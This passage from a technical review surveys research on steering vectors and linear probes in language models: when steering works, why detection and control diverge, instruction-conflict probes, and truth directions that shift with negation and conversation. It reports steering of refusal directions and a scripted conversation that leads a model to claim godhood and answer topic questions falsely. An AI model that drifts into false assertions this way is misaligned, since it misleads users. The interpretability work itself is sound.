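Braun also used logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the shape of each group as well as its mean, to look for other directions that separated the activations. Even for the less steerable behaviors, the positive and negative activations hardly overlapped along these directions. This doesn't establish that the difference in means missed a better direction, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and examined the separation on those same activations. With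 so many coordinates, some flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, however they are labeled. Checking whether the separation is real would require new activations.

Separation along the discriminant direction also did not correlate significantly with d′ along the steering vector. Anyone who calls a behavior "separable" therefore has to say along which direction.

Sparse autoencoder features don't come from contrastive pairs, so these measurements don't apply to them directly. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature's steerability can be predicted from how crowded its direction is by others in the dictionary, compared with how crowded the other features are. How often features were active together did not reliably predict steerability.

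### Reading the answer before the last layer

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes a different kind of predictor that also tries to identify representation failures. He takes activations from earlier layers, converts them into next-token scores as the model does at its final layer, and measures how often the correct token ranks first. He calls this frequency linear accessibility. He also trains a small non-linear network to recover the answer from the same activations.

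Billa uses the two scores to distinguish three cases. If even the non-linear network fails, the model hasn't yet represented the concept at that layer, so no steering method can work there. If the network succeeds but accessibility is low, the concept is present in a form that a difference-in-means vector can't use. If accessibility is high, such a vector should work.

He tested this on 24 sets of factual or linguistic prompts, each with two possible kinds of answer. Each set's peak accessibility across layers predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. "Continent", with a peak accessibility of about 0.7, steered well, but concepts involving odd and even numbers, which peaked below 0.05, hardly steered. The result depended on closely matched prompts. Across a more varied collection of tasks, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically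 significant.

Near the end of the network, the correlation should be strong, because an added vector can easily change a concept that the output conversion can already decode. In earlier layers, low accessibility is harder to interpret. Billa describes the middle case as non-linear encoding, but the concept could still lie along a direction that later layers rotate into the form the output requires. For example, Billa steers refusal at a middle layer and justifies this by how well the refusal direction separates the activations, without using accessibility. The method also requires a correct next token, which traits such as sycophancy don't have.

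### Choosing a layer

Geometry may help find the best layer for steering a behavior, even if it can't explain why the behavior steers badly. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested d′ for this purpose on five behaviors in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They compared a full search of 22 layers at five strengths (110 steered runs) with steering only at the layer with the highest d′ (five runs) or at the three layers with the highest d′ (15 runs).

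On multiple-choice questions, the single layer achieved a median of 83% of the improvement found by the full search, and the best of the three layers achieved 97%. Hallucination was the main exception. In Gemma 2 9B, steering raised the share of answers showing hallucination from 32% to 76% with the three-layer method, but to 96% with the full search. The main comparison doesn't include three randomly chosen layers or a fixed middle layer, so it doesn't show how much of the success is due to d′. The test sets were also small, with only 50 questions per behavior.

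Hundia and colleagues then built new vectors from free-text responses and had a language model score the steered text. When they averaged activations over the whole response, the top layer by d′ gave a median of 89% of the full search's improvement, and the top three gave 100%. When they used only the last token, the figures fell to 33% and 90%. So d′ can help choose a layer for free text, but its reliability depends on which tokens the activations come from.

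They also tried to check individual outputs by running the model on the finished steered text without the vector and recording which side of the midpoint between the two groups the activation fell on. On multiple-choice questions, this matched the model's answer almost perfectly for the three behaviors with a d′ of about 5 or more, but did little better than chance for survival instinct and sycophancy, which had a d′ of about 2. In free text, results varied widely across behaviors and models. Even the successful checks only detected an answer the model had already given, which is easier than predicting whether steering will work.

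### From answer letters to free text

Both Braun's correlations and those of Bhattarai and Alhanai come from scores for answer tokens, such as A or B. Hundia and colleagues did test free text, but their results concern which layer to use for a given behavior, not which behaviors can be steered. A straight-line slope also describes steering in free text poorly, because too strong a push makes the output incoherent.

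*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often steering succeeds, using 1.4 million steered responses from three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. The responses covered 150 concepts, from using emojis to adopting a persona. A response counted as a success only if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Some concepts had a wide range of useful strengths, but for others a small increase was enough to go from no effect to incoherent text. Averaged over all the strengths tested, difference-in-means vectors succeeded only 16% to 22% of the time.

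Fan and colleagues predicted these outcomes from measurements of the steered run itself. They generated the first few tokens with the vector added, ran the model on the same tokens without it, and compared the activations at several layers. A classifier then used these comparisons to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. For difference-in-means vectors, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, averaged about 0.72 out of 1 over the three outcomes on concepts left out of its training data. This method takes more compute than calculating d′ because it needs a short steered run for each prompt and strength, but it can account for how the later layers respond to the added vector.

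## Why can a direction detect a behavior without controlling it?

A probe may detect a behavior almost perfectly, yet do nothing useful when researchers add its weights to the activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a signal that predicts, before a model answers, whether the answer will be correct. The paper tests seven ways of steering with this signal, including the probe's weights and the difference in means, and none consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions. The tests were small, but the failure makes sense, because pushing an activation toward "about to be correct" doesn't supply a fact the model lacks. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports similar gaps between detection and control in several domains, including tool-using agents that failed to act even though a probe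 scored 99%.

Researchers warned against overinterpreting probe results before steering became common. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe must learn random labels. If it succeeds, its accuracy on the real labels may reflect what the probe can memorize rather than what the model encodes. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe detects and tests whether the model's predictions change. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on that information.

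Even when the information is present in the activations and the model uses it, the best probe generally points in a different direction from the difference in means.

### The best detector

Suppose that activations with and without a behavior form two groups. Their means differ by δ, the difference-in-means vector, and both groups vary around their means with the same covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. If a probe has weights w, the projected means are w·δ apart, and the projections within each group have variance wᵀΣw. The best probe maximizes

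(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw),

which is the square of d′ along w. At the maximum the gradient is zero, which requires Σw to be a multiple of δ. The best weights are therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ.

For example, suppose δ = (1, 0) and both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then Σ has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and Σ⁻¹δ is a multiple of (1, −0.9). The cosine between this vector and δ is 1/√1.81 ≈ 0.74, so they are about 42° apart.

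The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so on its own it doesn't help detect the behavior. But it shares most of the first coordinate's random variation, so subtracting 0.9 times its value from the first coordinate removes most of that variation. If the groups follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies 31% of activations along δ, where d′ is 1. Along (1, −0.9), the variance falls from 1 to 0.19, d′ rises to 2.3, and the share misclassified drops to 13%.

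The same subtraction can make the probe a poor steering vector. Suppose later layers produce the behavior when the sum of the two coordinates is high enough. Adding δ, which is (1, 0), raises the sum by 1, but adding the probe vector, (1, −0.9), raises it by only 0.1. Adding the probe vector also moves the activation to an unusual place, because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together. It shifts the activation by about four standard deviations along the probe's direction, while adding δ shifts it by only one standard deviation along δ's direction.

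The difference in means can also fail to control the behavior. If later layers responded only to the second coordinate, adding (1,0) would have no effect, even though the first coordinate distinguishes the groups. The effect of adding a small vector depends on the gradient of the model's output, which isn't used to compute either δ or Σ⁻¹δ.

### Filters and patterns

This problem also occurs in neuroimaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a case in which one sensor records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first isolates the brain signal, so the best classifier gives both sensors equally large weights. A surgeon who used those weights to locate the brain signal might therefore operate in the wrong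 place.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the direction in which the data change with the signal. For a single signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix Σ gives the pattern. In the example above, Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which lies along δ. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the term "suppressor variables" for inputs like the heartbeat sensor and notes that, for this type of classifier, multiplying by Σ removes their influence completely.

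Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied the distinction to neural networks in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They trained an image classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. They found a direction for the background by taking the difference in mean activations between pictures of the same birds on land and on water. They then penalized the classifier during training for responding to changes along that direction.

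When the network that produced the activations was frozen, seven versions of this penalty all raised accuracy above 94%, even on the hardest combination of bird and background. The original background probe worked as well as before, so the background was still readable from the activations after the classifier had largely stopped depending on it.

The penalty worked much less well along the filter, Σ⁻¹δ, where accuracy on the hardest combination was 61% to 63%. Fel and colleagues suggest that the penalty then applies to directions in which activations hardly vary, so the classifier can still use the background along other directions. The two-coordinate example shows a related problem with ablation. Ablating the direction (1, −0.9) leaves the group means 0.67 apart, so a new probe can still detect the behavior, whereas ablating δ makes the means coincide, so no linear probe can separate the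 groups.

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder's weights act as filters and the decoder's directions act as patterns. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify one.

In practice, Σ⁻¹δ isn't always the better detector, because researchers have to estimate Σ, which has more than eight million distinct entries when activations have 4,096 coordinates. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* describes a large benchmark on Gemma 2 in which difference-in-means probes detected concepts best. But prompting controlled the model better than any method that steered its representations, so using δ for both detection and steering doesn't guarantee good control either.

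### What an angle between two vectors means

The 42° angle in the example depends on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues explain this by distinguishing probes from displacements, which are differences between activations. If we change coordinates by multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw for its output to stay the same.

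For example, suppose the displacement v and the probe's weights w are both (1,1), and we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10. The displacement becomes (10,1) and the probe's weights become (0.1,1). Adding the displacement still raises the probe's output by 2, but the cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 to about 0.2, although we only changed the units of one coordinate.

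The angle between Σ⁻¹δ and δ also depends on the coordinates. It is zero in coordinates where the activations within each group vary equally in every direction. Park and colleagues estimated an inner product from the covariance of word vectors, and it had a similar effect at the last layer, making the probe and the steering vector coincide.

Comparing a probe with a displacement by angle requires a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Yao and colleagues prove that, without a metric, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that works consistently in every coordinate system is the one that turns every probe into zero. Adding a probe's weights to an activation requires even more, because the length of the weights then matters as well as their direction. If we multiply all coordinates by 10, displacements become ten times longer and probe weights ten times shorter, but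 the cosine between them stays the same.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model comes with particular coordinates, so its angles are facts about that model. But they argue that anyone who draws a more general conclusion has to show that the angles are stable across training runs. The problem is most concrete inside attention heads, where we can change the coordinates of some vectors without changing the model's output. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, where most steering takes place, but even there an angle doesn't show how the later layers respond to steering.

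### Invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the direction that detects one kind of hallucination and the direction that controls it. The researchers asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000, a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

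The researchers then looked for a direction that would make the model refuse to answer. They used the output matrix, which has a row of weights for each token. They averaged the rows for words such as "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes". For detection, they contrasted cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris". The cosine between the refusal and detection directions was 0.12. A second detection direction, the difference in means between activations for invented and real entities, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Adding this second detection direction made the model refuse less often.

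The cosine of 0.12 is weak evidence about the model, because the two word lists overlap. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", and "It" appears in both with opposite signs. If the rows for all the words were orthogonal and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The overlap may also explain why the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and barely changed with instruction tuning, which Galeone and colleagues attribute to pretraining. The −0.06 is more informative, because the detection direction in that comparison doesn't depend on a word list.

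The comparison also involves two different properties, since the probe detects whether an entity is invented and the refusal direction concerns how the model responds. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which differ in the same way. A fairer test would compare the refusal direction with a probe that separates invented entities the model refused to discuss from those it made up answers about.

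Galeone and colleagues also rotated the hand-picked detection direction 15° toward the refusal direction and steered with the result. On harder questions, such as who signed the invented "Treaty of Valmora", refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. They describe this as partly bridging the gap, but they did not report results for the unrotated vector on these questions. In an earlier test with 20 invented entities, the model refused 60% of the time without steering, 85% with the unrotated vector, 90% with the rotated one, and 80% with only the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. The results for the three vectors differ by only one or two questions, so we can't tell whether the rotation helped or whether the refusal direction steers better than the detection direction.

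### One vector for both jobs

Galeone and colleagues contrasted hallucination with output format. When they asked Gemma for JSON, a structured data format, it always wrapped its answer in the markers that set off a block of code. Their vector for this behavior was the output row for an opening brace minus the output row for the marker. Projection on this vector distinguished wrapped answers from unwrapped ones. Adding the vector at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from all the test answers, while none of 100 random vectors had any effect.

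The last-layer formula for log-odds makes this result unsurprising. Near the end of the network, the difference between two output rows can both measure and change the preference for one token over the other, but most behaviors don't come down to a choice between two tokens.

Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between the detection and control directions does not predict whether a behavior can be steered. When they computed the detection direction from activations, it was nearly orthogonal to the control direction for both behaviors, even though format was easy to steer. The apparent cosine of 1 for format came from using the same vector for detection and control.

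There is also no single detection direction to compare, since two directions each separated invented from real entities almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. The cosine also didn't predict what a model does without steering. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented entity, whereas Gemma made up most of its answers.

Galeone and colleagues propose checking instead whether the control direction also detects the behavior. For format, the control direction had an AUC near 1, but for hallucination, the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. The check requires a working control direction, and two behaviors are too few to establish a rule.

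### Conflicting instructions

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between the system prompt, where a developer gives a chat model its instructions, and the user's message. For example, the system prompt might require JSON while the user asks for plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. The researchers avoided a mismatch between the detected property and the behavior by training probes on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow.

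At their best layers, the Σ⁻¹δ probe reached 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes), logistic regression 92% and the difference in means 81%. The difference in means was therefore only slightly better than a classifier given just the type of conflict and the style of the prompts, which reached 80%. The Σ⁻¹δ and difference-in-means directions were almost orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of 0.02 across layers.

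Balp-Straffon and colleagues used four of their 41 conflicts for steering and added each vector at layer 12. They excluded incoherent responses because one setting appeared to double compliance with the system prompt even though 98% of the outputs were repetitive loops.

| Vector added | Responses that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Σ⁻¹δ | 15.6% |
| Probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
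| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

Σ⁻¹δ separated the two outcomes best, but it had almost no useful effect and caused refusals and repetition. We would expect this from the two-coordinate example, because the weights that cancel noise don't have to match anything the later layers respond to.

The averaged vector is made only of probe weights, however, so probes can steer. Averaging may help by canceling what is specific to each conflict. Suppose each probe is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a specific part of length 2, with all these parts at right angles to one another. A single probe has a cosine of 0.45 with the shared part, while the average of four has a cosine of 0.71. But a probe trained on all the conflicts together pointed in nearly the same direction as the average and still steered less well, so canceling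 can't be the whole explanation. Balp-Straffon and colleagues think the conflicts with the largest differences between activations dominated that probe.

They did not report steering with the difference in means, so we can't tell whether it would have worked better than the average of the probes. The steering results also come from one model, and the probes came from the same four conflicts used to test steering. Even at the best steering strength, two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order hardly changed. Some apparent successes were errors in the automatic scoring. In one case, the system prompt required the present tense, but a reply in the future tense passed because it contained no past-tense verbs.

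### Steering toward an answer that the logit lens can't read

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. The logit lens, which Billa's measure of linear accessibility uses, applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an activation from an intermediate layer. This gives a score for every possible next token.

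This study used function vectors, which make a model perform a task without being shown examples of it. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the average activation after 15 incorrect examples from the average after 15 correct ones. Nadaf tested the vectors in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of the answers were correct. The logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer of the unsteered model, the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time.

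Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and both failed in one. In three, the lens recovered the answer but steering failed. Nadaf had expected this mismatch to be common. In the other ten, steering worked although the lens did not recover the answer at any layer. For example, the base Llama model named the correct capital in up to 88% of cases when steered at layer 4, while the lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6%.

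A trained probe might still work where the logit lens fails, just as it might where accessibility is low in Billa's study. Suppose an early layer stores a concept in the first coordinate, later layers move it to the second, and the output matrix uses only the second. At the early layer, the lens can't detect the concept, but a probe on the first coordinate works perfectly. Nadaf acknowledges that the lens may not suit early layers but didn't test the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. Nadaf's results therefore don't show that steering works through information that no linear probe can read.

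The scoring may also explain some of the gap. Nadaf counted a steered response as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, which was five tokens long for most tasks. The lens covers only the next token. If the model wrote "the city of Paris", steering would therefore succeed and the lens would fail. In the task of naming a word's first letter, even a response that repeated the whole word would count as correct.

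Besides, the same function vector has to work for about 90 countries, so it can't point toward all of their capitals. Nadaf concludes that it specifies the task and that later layers compute the answer. In support of this, converting the vectors themselves into token scores produced meaningless lists of words, even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy. Steering also worked best in early layers, from 2 to 8 in Llama, while the lens read answers best in layers 28 to 32. Because the lens was used to look for answers, the study doesn't show that the task itself is unreadable.

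### Similar vectors, different results

Nadaf also wrote eight prompt templates for each task, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =", built a separate vector from each, and tested whether a vector built with one template works on another. Across 4,032 pairs of templates, the cosine between the two templates' vectors barely predicted the resulting accuracy. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model, and adding the cosine explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

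This fits Braun's finding that different types of prompt can produce nearly orthogonal vectors with similar average effects. It is also consistent with the correlation between mean cosine and steerability, because mean cosine measures how closely the activation differences used to compute one vector agree, not how similar two vectors are. A vector's effectiveness on its own template predicted transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93, but researchers can measure that effectiveness only by steering.

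## Why does the same direction act differently across contexts?

Tan and colleagues found that one steering vector can strengthen a behavior on some questions and weaken it on others. Since the vector is the same, the difference must come from the activations it is added to and from how the later layers respond. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) expresses the effect of a small steering change as the product of three numbers, all of which depend on the context.

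### The effect of a small push

Adding the same small vector v to a middle-layer activation can change the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, by different amounts in different contexts. The change is approximately Jv, where the Jacobian J is a table with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that coordinate increases. J differs between contexts because the later layers are non-linear and also take input from the rest of the text.

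Let uᵢ be the change in token i's logit and pᵢ its probability. The derivative of the softmax gives

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where ū is the average of all the logit changes, weighted by probability. A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average.

Shafran and Geva measure a concept by the total probability of a list of tokens that express it. Let rᵢ be 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for the rest. Adding up the changes for the listed tokens gives

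Σ rᵢpᵢ(uᵢ − ū) = Cov(r, u),

the covariance between being on the list and the change in logit, with each token weighted by its probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in concept probability ≈ SD(u) × SD(r) × Corr(r, u).

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output overall. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability, so it is near zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. The third, alignment, is positive if the push favors the concept's tokens over the others and negative if it favors the others.

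Suppose a model has only three tokens, "green", "blue" and "red", and the concept is "green". If a vector adds 1 to the logit of "green" and leaves the other logits unchanged, the formula reduces to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "green". In the rows below where p is 0.40, "blue" has a probability of 0.50 and "red" has a probability of 0.10.

| Change in logits | p before | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | First-order change in p |
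|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green" +1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.0099 |
| "green" +1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | +0.24 |
| "green" −1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −1 | −0.24 |
| "blue" +1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.82 | −0.20 |
| all three +1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.49 | undefined | 0 |

A one-unit push raises the probability of "green" by 0.017 in the first row and 0.244 in the second, so the same change in the logits has about 15 times the effect when "green" is already a plausible next word. The formula gives a ratio of about 24 because it is accurate only for smaller pushes.

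The first two rows also show that the factors can decrease together. Capacity weights each logit change by the token's probability, so a vector that affects only a rare token has low capacity as well as low responsiveness.

### Measuring the three factors

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They added each concept's difference-in-means vector to activations in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. The increase in the concept's probability was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding the vector could make the concept less likely.

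The formula is an identity for small pushes, so some pattern of this kind had to appear. The experiment shows that the formula still holds for pushes of a practical size. It also shows that the three factors often differ, with exactly one of them low in 26% to 31% of the cases compared.

In one example, researchers added the vector for green at different tokens in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and calculated the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. The last token had the highest capacity, but the vector's alignment there was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Adding the vector at that earlier word had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the last token, even though the word comes seven tokens before the end.

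Capacity is concentrated in a small part of activation space. Shafran and Geva calculated the effective number of directions to which the output is sensitive. The median was 23 in Qwen, 25 in Gemma and 47 in Llama, or about 1% of the dimensions. If the output responded equally to 25 directions and to nothing else, a vector within that subspace would have about 12 times the capacity of a random one. The difference-in-means vectors had only 1.9 times the capacity of random vectors, and linear probes 1.4 times, so both seem to lie mostly outside the sensitive subspace.

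A context's responsiveness limits the effect of any steering vector, even a random one. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. This limit is fairly loose, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens.

To see how much alignment varies, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would raise a concept most efficiently in each of eight neutral texts. In most of the models, the directions for one concept in different contexts had cosine similarities below 0.2, and in early layers they were almost orthogonal. In a given context, a direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the best direction's alignment.

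These figures probably exaggerate how much the concept's representation changes across contexts. A concept's token list includes every token found in its example texts but not in the neutral ones, so the best direction may promote one word in one context and a different word in another. Even when the best directions have low cosines with each other, their average can be closer to each of them. If many vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.2, their average has a cosine of about 0.45 with each.

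The researchers then used the sensitive subspace to build better steering vectors. For each concept and layer, they averaged the sensitivity over many contexts, kept the 128 most sensitive directions, and trained a linear probe restricted to their span. Compared with ordinary probes, the new probes raised steering scores, which combine concept expression and fluency, by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The new probes narrow the gap between detection and control, but they often steered only about as well as the difference in means, which takes much less computation. Averaging over contexts helped, so the sensitive directions can't be completely different in every context.

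Shafran and Geva tested the role of context more directly by keeping the vector fixed and varying where they added it. Before the model generated each token, they used the formula to predict the effect of steering at every earlier position, then steered only the quarter of positions with the best predicted effect. This beat steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average.

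### Truth and negation

Truth is the best-studied case of a direction that changes with context. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded LLaMA-2 models' activations at the end of simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They found that true and false statements separate along a line, and that in the larger models a probe trained on one topic often works on others.

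*The Geometry of Truth* also tests whether the direction affects the model's answers. In this test, LLaMA-2-13B labels statements about Spanish words as true or false, and the vector is the difference in means computed from statements about cities and their negations. Adding the vector to the model's activations on false statements scored 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats them exactly like true ones. Subtracting it on true statements, to make the model treat them as false, scored 0.97.

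But a vector built by contrasting likely and unlikely final words in text unrelated to facts scored 0.70 and 0.54. True statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text than false ones (r = 0.95), so the test doesn't fully separate truth from plausibility.

Negation separates them. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "Paris" and "France" still belong together. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that a truth classifier trained only on statements without "not" failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a second direction. They approximate the activation for a statement as

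a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-dependent one. True affirmative statements lie further along t_P than false ones, but the order is reversed for negated statements.

The difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the dot product of these two differences is

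4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

A direction learned from affirmative statements therefore classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if the two are equally long, and swaps true and false if t_P is longer. This is the same kind of interaction as the one between shape and color in Yang and colleagues' analysis.

The second term may have a simpler interpretation than "truth that depends on polarity". The product τ·s is 1 when the two names belong together, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 when they don't. A feature for close association, which Marks and Tegmark had suggested as an explanation, would produce this term. The apparent interaction between truth and polarity would then come from the choice of labels, as with the discs in Othello.

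The relative strength of the two directions changes from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation each explains in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, while probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements and their negations were first opposite, then orthogonal and finally aligned.

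Bürger and colleagues examined the Llama model only at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the computation, not a universal property of truth.

Even where both directions matter, one is enough to detect whether a statement is true, as long as it is derived from both affirmative and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues built a detector from t_G, with small corrections for polarity and sentence length. It classified statements on new topics with 94% accuracy, and clear lies and honest replies in role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding termites, with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 75% on sentences that joined two claims with "and" or "or".

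Poulis and colleagues found that probes could separate true from false statements in later layers for arithmetic than for simpler facts. They also found that asking the model to judge correctness changed the probe directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites a related proposal by Ying and colleagues that truth directions range from general ones to ones specific to a single domain.

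### Truth over a conversation

Earlier text can also reverse a truth direction, and unlike negation, it does so without changing the sentence itself. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and placed each question in the model's context twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". A linear probe then classified each answer as factual or not from the activation at that answer.

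They summarized the results with a margin score. Let φ be the probe's score for an answer, which is higher the more factual the answer appears. Then

margin = sum over questions of [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)].

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means that the probe still distinguishes the answers but tends to score the factual one lower.

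Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer, with two examples. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%, and the first probe's margin turned negative. The probe apparently tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one.

The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labeling the answers by the facts. Tracking the expected answer would no longer work, because that answer is wrong in half of the training data.

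They tested this probe on two scripted conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because the "factual" answer to whether a model has conscious experiences is open to dispute.

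A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed similar but weaker reversals, and a 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Only the opposite-day result replicated in Qwen3 14B, because the model answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation.

### Did the direction change its meaning?

The direction may stand for something different after the conversation. Or it may always have stood for something like "what the current speaker would assert", and the speaker has changed. Lampinen and colleagues favor the second explanation, and several of their experiments support it. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Conversations written by another model had much the same effect as ones in which Gemma wrote its own replies, so the effect doesn't require the model to have made the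 claims itself.

Stories had much less effect, even one about a civilization inside the sun, presumably because the model can write a story without speaking as someone who believes it. When the researchers ended the chakra conversation with a request to review it for problems and a reply criticizing the earlier answers, the margin for the chakra questions recovered much, but not all, of its loss.

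The role explanation also fits better than the idea that falsehoods earlier in the conversation make every later statement look false. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small model, a truth direction arises because false statements tend to occur together. If that effect explained the change here, the general questions should have shifted too.

But the opposite-day training complicates the role explanation. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, s is 1 when the speaker asserts what is true and −1 when they assert the opposite. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and opposite-day examples should therefore cancel the term with s and leave the general truth direction. The new probe still reversed in conversation, so adopting a believer's role must affect the activations differently from an explicit instruction to answer backwards.

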